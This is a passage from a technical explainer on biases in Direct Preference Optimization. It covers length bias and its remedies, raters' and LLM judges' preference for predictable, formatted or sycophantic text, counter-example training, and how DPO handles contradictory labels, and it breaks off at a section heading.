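With β = 0.1, DPO turns an average difference in the data into a change ten times as large in the model's own answers. That would add 39 tokens for HH-RLHF and 27 for TL;DR, making answers roughly 50% and 70% longer, respectively. Real answer lengths have a long tail, which pushes the average up further. The formula also predicts more lengthening at lower β, as Park and colleagues found. It gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it assumes that training runs to the end and that no other feature explains why the longer answers won.

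At a low β, even a tiny reward for length makes a large increase in length optimal, so the calculation doesn't require a flaw in DPO.

### Why the token sum matters

Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is its implicit reward:

implicit reward = β · Σ log( π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) )

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. If training changes every token by the same small amount, a long answer accumulates a larger change than a short one.

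Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio per token is +0.03 for the chosen answer and +0.01 for the rejected one. The third column of the table gives the margin for different lengths. In the last column, both answers have become less probable, with log-ratios per token of −0.01 for the chosen answer and −0.03 for the rejected one. The difference per token is 0.02 in both columns.

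| Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Margin, both more probable | Margin, both less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 0.8 |

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO learns to be verbose because it overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. The table supports the claim about over- and underestimation only when both answers are becoming more probable. When both are becoming less probable, which is common in DPO, the error has the opposite sign. A larger margin also reduces a pair's gradient weight, so an overestimated pair has less influence in this respect.

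Another effect, which doesn't depend on the sign, arises because the direction of a training step, ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x), is also a sum over tokens. At every position before the end, an answer continues where it could have stopped. When a 300-token answer beats a 100-token one, the step raises the probability of continuing at about 300 positions and lowers it at about 100. When the shorter answer wins, the numbers are reversed. The push on length therefore grows with the difference in length, so a few pairs with very different lengths can outweigh many pairs with similar ones.

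To test the dependence on length, Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B on each subset and averaged each resulting model's scores on five benchmarks.

| Training data | Standard DPO | Equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
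| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The model scored 49.7 before training. Standard DPO on the short-winner data did severe damage, and accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 37% to 6%. The last column shows results for the same pairs and labels, but with a loss that counts the same number of tokens from both answers (described below). This avoids nearly all of the damage. Only the loss changed, so the labels alone can't have caused the collapse. Part of the difference may reflect gentler training, since the modified loss uses fewer tokens.

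### A penalty for each token

Park and colleagues corrected the problem by changing the objective from which DPO is derived. They subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is a positive number chosen in advance. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and leads to

loss = −log σ( margin + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Although the sign looks wrong at first, giving a longer winner a bonus means the model learns less from that pair, because the loss falls as the sum inside σ rises. If the winner is shorter, the extra term is negative and the model learns more. One can also read the term as an assumption that raters give every extra token α points, whatever it contains.

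This method, known as R-DPO, brought answer lengths on both datasets close to those of the SFT model. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the datasets' chosen answers, the win rate rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising β also shortens answers, but at equal average length, models trained with a low β and the penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR than models trained with β = 0.5.

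The penalty does the most harm when an answer needs to be long. Suppose a complete proof of 1,000 tokens beats a sketch of 200. With α = 0.005 the extra term is 4, so at the start of training the pair has a gradient weight of σ(−4) ≈ 0.02 instead of 0.5. If a careless rater had preferred the sketch, the weight would be 0.98, so the wrong label would affect training far more than the correct one. In the MultiPref votes, by contrast, the advantage of length levels off at about one point.

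A good value of α also depends on the dataset. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues first tried 0.02, which they give as the published strength. The average answer shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's average, and an automatic judge rated the trained model below the untrained one.

### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

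margin = (β/|y⁺|) log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − (β/|y⁻|) log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

Averaging the change per token assumes that the average, not the total, reflects an answer's quality. Because the averages are much smaller than the sums, β has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the ordinary β by multiplying it by the typical answer length in the training data. For a typical length of 200 tokens, β = 0.1 becomes 20, and the margin is then 0.4 in all six cases in the table of token sums.

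Several developers have adopted length-normalised DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with β = 5, and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared three methods, including standard DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 47.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after length-normalised DPO, compared with 46.2 after standard DPO and 42.6 before training. The largest gains were in maths and coding.

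Normalisation doesn't always help, though. *SimPO* (2024) reports that it significantly improved DPO in only one of the settings tested, where the data had a strong length bias. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding it to another variant of DPO significantly lowered the scores on two chat benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the loss now favours a high average reward per token instead of a high total. Normalisation without a larger β also weakens the restraint on the model, as the paper notes, and this may cause some of the harm.

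Averaging doesn't penalise long answers directly, but it reduces how much the model learns from each token in them. With β = 20, each token in the 1,000-token proof has a coefficient of 20/1,000 = 0.02, while each token in the 200-token sketch has a coefficient of 20/200 = 0.1. Even if the proof won because of one decisive step, each token in that step gets only a fifth of the weight of a token in the sketch.

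SimPO averages log-probabilities and drops the reference model. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with it on HH-RLHF, the model's answers averaged 15 tokens. Where a good answer would have offered the user some links, the model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the SFT model's in 79% of cases, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that a shortened answer is complete.

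### Counting equally many tokens

Lu and colleagues considered averaging but worried that it smooths out differences between tokens. Their own method, SamPO, keeps the sum and draws equally many tokens from each answer:

margin = β · Σ (log-ratios of m random tokens of y⁺) − β · Σ (log-ratios of m random tokens of y⁻), with m = min(|y⁺|, |y⁻|)

In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, the margin averages 0.2 whichever answer is longer. The method assumes that a random sample represents the whole answer. In the example with the proof and the sketch, each step uses only 200 of the proof's 1,000 tokens, so it will usually miss the decisive ones. A long winner isn't penalised for its length, but the model may need many passes to learn why it won.

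On UltraFeedback, SamPO gave Tülu 2 13B a slightly better benchmark average than DPO (53.0 against 52.8) and shorter answers (339 tokens against 372). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 64.2 with SamPO and 62.8 with DPO, and the answers were 375 and 422 tokens long. Human annotators also compared versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play, and found 78% of answers acceptable after SamPO and 72% after DPO. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

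That exception is less surprising than it looks, because equal token counts remove an imbalance in the loss but don't change the labels. If raters choose the longer answer 73% of the time, a model can still learn that longer answers win. Averaging doesn't change the labels either.

### Treating length as an instruction

Cai and colleagues try to teach the model explicitly about length, in the hope that it will then stop using length as a stand-in for quality. Their method, Rc-DPO, adds comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. For each chosen answer, they write a second version of the prompt with a length limit that the answer breaks, such as "150 words or less" for an answer of 300. The original prompt then counts as the better match. For each rejected answer, they add a limit that it meets, and the prompt with the limit counts as the better match. Write s(x,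 y) = β log( π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y) ), where x⁻ is the prompt with the broken limit and x⁺ the one with the limit that is met. The added loss is

−log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x⁻, y⁺) ) − log σ( s(x⁺, y⁻) − s(x, y⁻) )

Here π(x, y) is the probability of the prompt and the answer together. If it were the probability of the answer alone, the constant Z(x) would differ between the two prompts and so would not cancel. Training uses these comparisons along with the original pairs, which roughly doubles the amount of data.

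The results cover four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 33.5% (517) | 40.4% (583) | 45.4% (208) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4% (261) | 34.2% (235) | 44.6% (228) |
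| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 46.3% (436) | 49.1% (466) | 58.1% (202) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5% (248) | 42.6% (216) | 64.3% (205) |

These are large gains, though nobody has derived why explicit limits should remove an implicit bias. The method depends on how the model generalises, and the original pairs keep their skewed labels. Both kinds of added comparison seem necessary, since leaving out either kind brought reward models' accuracy on quality back to about the level of ordinary training, or below it.

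Rc-DPO does not penalize length itself, and its limits include minimum as well as maximum lengths, so it should do little harm to long answers that users ask for. It could make answers too short when a prompt needs a long answer but doesn't ask for one. The base models wrote less than half as much after Rc-DPO as after DPO, and an average win rate over everyday prompts could hide some answers that became too short.

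### Estimating the raters' bias

BA-DPO corrects for the raters directly, by adding to the loss the annotator bias from the extended Bradley–Terry model of Ferrara and colleagues. It learns the size of that bias, θ, along with the language model:

loss = −log σ( margin + θ(δ⁺ − δ⁻) )

For length, δ is 1 for a markedly longer answer and 0 otherwise, so the extra term is θ when that answer wins, −θ when it loses, and 0 when the lengths are similar. Each annotator can have a separate θ, but a single shared θ removed the bias from the model about equally well. R-DPO has the same structure but uses a fixed bias of α per token, whereas BA-DPO estimates the size of the bias and doesn't increase it with every extra word.

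No one can tell from the votes how much of a shared preference for length is bias. BA-DPO resolves this by starting θ at zero and giving it a much higher learning rate than the language model, so that θ accounts for most of the shared preference. θ settled at about 0.8 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 8 billion. Both are below 0.99, the value at which BA-DPO would treat every win by a longer answer as bias.

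Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on MultiPref with β = 0.1 and measured how accurately each model's implicit reward predicts held-out votes. The gap in the table is the accuracy on pairs with markedly different lengths minus the accuracy on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests the model has learned the raters' preference for long answers, and a negative gap suggests it has learned to prefer short ones.

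| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.10 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |

SamPO lengthened the smaller model's answers even more than DPO did, as one might expect when most of the problem lies with the raters. R-DPO came closest to the reference length but overshot and reversed the bias. BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening and brought the gap close to zero. (Ferrara and colleagues ran the other methods themselves, with a single setting for each in this comparison, so better tuning might narrow the differences.)

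BA-DPO can still undervalue an answer that needs to be long, though by less than a penalty per token would. With θ = 0.8, the winning proof starts with a gradient weight of 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the sketch had won, its weight would start at 0.69. Because θ doesn't depend on the prompt, BA-DPO lowers the weight of a winning proof as much as that of a padded reply to a simple question. If longer answers won mainly because they contained information that readers wanted, the method discards some of that preference too.

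It is hard to tell whether the answers became better or worse. For the 8B model, the automatic judge's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO, so BA-DPO's lower score than DPO's (6.1 against 6.5) may only reflect its shorter answers. Suppressing length can also make training amplify another feature instead, such as formatting. The effect on quality can also change later in training. In *Olmo 3*, controlling length at the DPO stage caused some loss in benchmark performance at first, but the model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

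## Do raters reward familiar phrasing and formatting?

When two answers are equally long and equally correct, raters often favour the one that uses the wording most readers would expect or puts its points in a bulleted list. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the preference for familiar or predictable text "typicality bias". They trace it to well-known findings in psychology that people come to like what they see often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

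### A reward for predictable text

To put this into a formula, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of how familiar a text is. They use its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it. (A base model has only learned to predict text and has had no training as an assistant.) They then suppose that raters reward

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

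They estimated α on HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating, using only the difference in average log-likelihood per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points if it goes from one standard deviation less predictable than its rival to one standard deviation more predictable. Using all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a second predictor, gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

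The evidence from other datasets is weaker. For four of them, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the chosen answer was also the more likely one under each of five base models. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure, from the TL;DR summaries, could be due to chance. The counts also don't control for correctness, and the UltraFeedback shares, 57.5% to 60.2%, are based on labels from GPT-4, not human raters.

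### How the preference narrows a model's answers

In the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that the reference model is also the base model that measures familiarity. Putting the biased reward into that solution gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^((r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x))/β) = π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

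because e^((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref^(α/β). When several answers are equally useful, the factor with r_true is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the reference model with every probability raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already likely.

If the reference model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then with γ = 2 the more likely joke's probability rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69.

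| α/β | γ | Likelier joke | Other joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.1, an α of only 0.4 is enough to produce the third row. To keep its original 40%, the rarer joke would have to be better by α · ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.16 points of reward. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives almost the same answer every time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one about a mugging each time.

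The HelpSteer estimate, α = 0.57, applies to the average log-likelihood per token, but this formula uses the total for the whole answer. If every answer has n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent becomes γ = 1 + α/(βn). With β = 0.1, that is 1.57 for answers of 10 tokens and 1.03 for answers of 200. Putting the estimate straight into the formula would wrongly give 6.7.

An exponent of 1.03 can still matter, because the total log-likelihoods of long answers differ widely. The bias multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(αd/β), where d is the difference in their log-likelihood per token. For d = 0.1, the factor is about 1.8, whatever the length. Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure familiarity, whereas the reference model in DPO is usually an SFT model, which may assign different likelihoods.

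### Is predictable text simply better?

The HelpSteer pairs are matched only on correctness. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and any of these could raise both a text's likelihood and its helpfulness rating, in which case part of α would measure real quality. The narrowing follows either way, because the algebra requires only that reward rise with log-likelihood. But the right remedy depends on why raters preferred likelier text. If they were rejecting garbled sentences, a correction that cancels the reward for likelihood would bring some of those sentences back.

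Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried and failed to get pairs of short stories from one model, Zephyr 7B, that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story made no measurable difference to predictability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did produce less predictable stories, but four of these scored only 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while their ordinary partners all scored 5. Choosing stories that happened to be less predictable worked no better, as two of the four in that sample scored 1 and 2.

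The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of these eight pairs. The test was very small, and the only raters were the two authors, who did not know which story was which. Still, it shows that likelihood and quality are hard to separate in stories written by a 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger model might write stories that are both surprising and coherent.

Another doubt is how much of the observed narrowing comes from preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt at each stage of Olmo 3's training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

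| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Most of the diversity was lost before the models were trained on any preference pairs. DPO had a small effect on the reasoning model partly because little diversity was left to remove. Some of the lost diversity also did no harm to lose, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Raters' taste can't explain all of the narrowing at the DPO stage, because many of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO data were never judged.

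Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias plausibly contributes to mode collapse, but this evidence does not show that it is the main cause.

### Do LLM judges favour text they can predict?

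LLM judges now supply many of the labels, and they may also have a typicality bias. Typicality is usually measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token and is low for predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

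Wataoka and colleagues suspected that model judges favour their own answers because they find them predictable. Four of the six open models for which they could compute perplexity favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the tendency was about as strong when another model had written the text. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results. Wataoka and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's perplexities, so their analysis omits the judge with the strongest self-preference. All of these models are now old.

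Newer work suggests that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between answers in different languages. One judge's preferences, those of M-Prometheus-14B, had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its choices. At equal perplexity, it still tended to favor English answers over Chinese ones.

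Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often LLM judges wrongly pass an answer that fails a stated criterion. They divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct, the ratio was above 1 for 10 of 12 judges and reached 20 for GPT-5. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.54. Self-preference was also related to how well a judge could identify its own answers, so recognition may contribute alongside predictability.

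If post-training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing by others. Using such a model to label preference pairs would then make each new generation's writing more predictable. In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage of training, from the base model onward, wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because base models can't follow instructions, the researchers compared the probabilities that the judge would name each story as the better one.

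As expected, the trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models did. Measured by the other family's base model, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But training hardly changed how the models judged stories. With length held constant, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The data rule out an increase of more than about 5 points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

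This is consistent with the finding that finished judges favour predictable text. The OLMo 2 base model already slightly favoured it before post-training, while the Zephyr family's base model did not. If the preference comes from pretraining, replacing a heavily trained judge with a lightly trained one won't remove it. The result is tentative because the study used only ten story prompts and each pair mixed stories from different training stages.

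The wording of the question made a far larger difference. The SFT version of Zephyr preferred a story with its words in scrambled order to the original 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but preferred the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier to study than familiarity because researchers can remove it without changing the words. In a sample of LMArena votes, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found lists in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. When GPT-4 was the judge, on the AlpacaEval benchmark, bold text appeared in 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers. These rates imply that a classifier using only the presence of bold text would predict GPT-4's choice with 63% accuracy and the human vote with 51.5%.

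These counts mix formatting with quality, since better models may also use more bold text. To separate the two, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers with a feature, removed only that feature, and asked GPT-4 and several other models to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting each tie as half a win. ArmoRM and FsfairX are open reward models, and Zephyr is a DPO-trained model scored by its implicit reward.

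| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | FsfairX | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 37.5 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 26.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 72.0 |
| Links | 87.3 | 27.0 | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 28.5 | 59.5 | 21.0 |

GPT-4 favoured every feature, but the other judges disagreed with it and with one another. An emoji helped an answer with GPT-4 but hurt it badly with FsfairX. Format bias therefore varies by judge, and a developer has to measure it for the judge they use.

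The test pairs also need checking. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish test set with faulty items. Correcting the items removed one apparent bias of LLM judges. The judges still preferred an answer with a bullet point to the same answer in plain text, but the size of that preference changed.

Zephyr's results are the most relevant to DPO, and they are hard to predict from its training data. In UltraFeedback, lists are about 7 percentage points more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, but Zephyr's implicit reward was about the same with or without them. Exclamation marks are slightly more common in rejected answers, but answers containing them received a higher implicit reward. Other features of the answers evidently affect how much weight a format receives.

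### How under 1% of the data can shift a reward model

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create a format bias. They started with UltraFeedback pairs and removed every pair that contained the format being tested. They added a small number of pairs whose two answers differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted answer as chosen, and trained a reward model on the mixture. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the formatted version.

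| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The full UltraFeedback set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about a hundred pairs. At 0.70%, a classifier that used only the format would be right on about 50.4% of the training pairs, barely better than guessing.

The log-linear model explains how such a weak predictor can matter. The answers in each added pair differ only in format, so the reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by giving weight to the format. No other pair reduces that weight, because the filtering has removed every formatted answer that lost. In ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose, a hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect. The experiment is therefore closer to a worst case, though the same situation could arise whenever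 a format is rare and nearly always wins.

The bias then carried over to DPO. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the model on these pairs. After training, it used more bold text and more lists. The size of the increase depended on which format the reward model had learned to favour, but even the reward model without any added pairs led to an increase.

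Online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers for the reward model to label, amplified the formats more than ordinary DPO did. In a test with another Llama model, one round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added to it. As the model uses a format more often, more of its next training pairs contain that format.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

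Some habits of phrasing can't be removed by deleting a few symbols, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied them by rewriting responses. It examined five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily).

For each feature, they built pairs of answers from 100 questions. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

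The models tested were four reward models trained on Skywork, a large mixture of preference data, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models' disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for list structure. Models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, so a strong preference for a format is not always an error. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

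Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, but the figure for jargon was only 54.4%. Yet across the test pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. A slight imbalance in the labels had apparently become a much stronger preference in the model, as happens with length. However, the rewritten answers exaggerate each feature, and people may object to heavy jargon when they would not notice the jargon in a natural answer.

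### Counter-examples and the opposite bias

One remedy is to add training pairs in which the rejected answer has the overvalued feature and the chosen answer doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to include it. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

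Results for individual features differed widely from the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so pairs that penalized these features moved the models further from human preferences. (With 100 questions per feature, chance could account for some of a 4- or 5-point change.) Anyone adding counter-examples therefore first needs to know how much people like the feature. The same pairs could be added to a DPO dataset, but the study covers only reward models and did not test whether the pairs would change what a DPO-trained model writes.

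In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built counter-examples on a larger scale and without targeting one feature at a time. They first identified six biases in judges. Besides length, these include preferences for concrete details such as figures and citations, correct or not, and for familiar knowledge, where a judge picks a well-known saying or fact over an answer that follows the prompt.

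They then created 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer is polished but wrong. For some, GPT-4 answered a similar but different question, so its answer was well written but missed the point. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate error, such as a false fact or an omission. The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, leaving only the difficult ones.

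Adding these pairs to the training data of a Llama 3 judge raised its accuracy on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-made test cases, from 66.3% to 85.0%. The FsfairX reward model improved from 71.3% to 77.5% overall, but its score on the familiar-knowledge cases fell from 11 out of 12 to 7. In the formatting tests of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the retrained FsfairX preferred bold text less often (77.5% of pairs, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

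These mixed results make sense given how the pairs were made. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that OffsetBias relies on general errors in the answers, not on the mechanism behind any particular bias. GPT-4 also wrote most of the rejected answers and various other models wrote the chosen ones, so the label again depends on which model wrote the answer. Park, Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from learning to reject GPT-4's style. They warn that a collection of counter-examples is biased in the opposite direction, and they recommend using it only to supplement other preference data.

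## What does DPO do with comparisons that contradict each other?

Adding counter-examples deliberately creates contradictions, because some pairs then reward a feature that others penalise. Most contradictions are unplanned. Two raters may give opposite labels to the same pair, or a rater may click on the wrong answer by mistake. Two teams may label nearly identical pairs by different standards. A group's preferences may also form a cycle, in which answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DPO can't satisfy every label when labels conflict, so training produces a compromise that depends on the cause of the conflict.

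### Opposite labels on the same pair

Raters disagree often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that they chose different winners for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. (The public version of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with the most disagreement.)

Suppose a share p of the labels on one pair favours answer A and the rest favour B. Write m for A's implicit reward minus B's. Each label for A contributes a loss of −log σ(m), and each label for B contributes −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

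−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = p, which means

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Opposite labels cancel completely only if they are equally common. At p = 0.7 the margin settles at 0.85. Since m is β times the change in the log-odds of A against B, the trained model's odds are

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

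*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result. The table gives the factor by which training multiplies the odds.

| Labels favouring A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 4,800 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 81 | 9 |

If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B and opinion is split 70:30 in favor of A, DPO at β = 0.1 produces a model that writes A about 4,800 times as often as B. The model would reproduce the 70:30 split only at β = 1. As with length, DPO is working as intended, because at a low β the optimal response to even a small difference in reward is a large change in the odds.

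The derivation assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling, and that the model can adjust the odds for this pair without affecting any other. Real models end up far from this result. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, normalised for length. Zephyr and Tülu 2, two DPO-trained models with 7 billion parameters, did so for 54% and 53% of pairs on one validation set. Perfect training would have brought both to about 97% at typical values of β. DPO also rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers. The loss depends only on the change in the odds, so even a large change can leave the worse answer ahead. Training therefore moves towards the figure of 4,800, but a real run may stop long before reaching it.

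Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so p is 1 in the data even if many other raters would have disagreed. The formula then gives an infinite factor. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can fit each answer separately, DPO widens the margins without limit. A larger β slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Opposite labels on the same pair do limit the margin, and even a 90:10 split stops it at 2.2. Developers remove that limit when they replace several raters' votes with the majority's choice.

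### What happens to minority preferences

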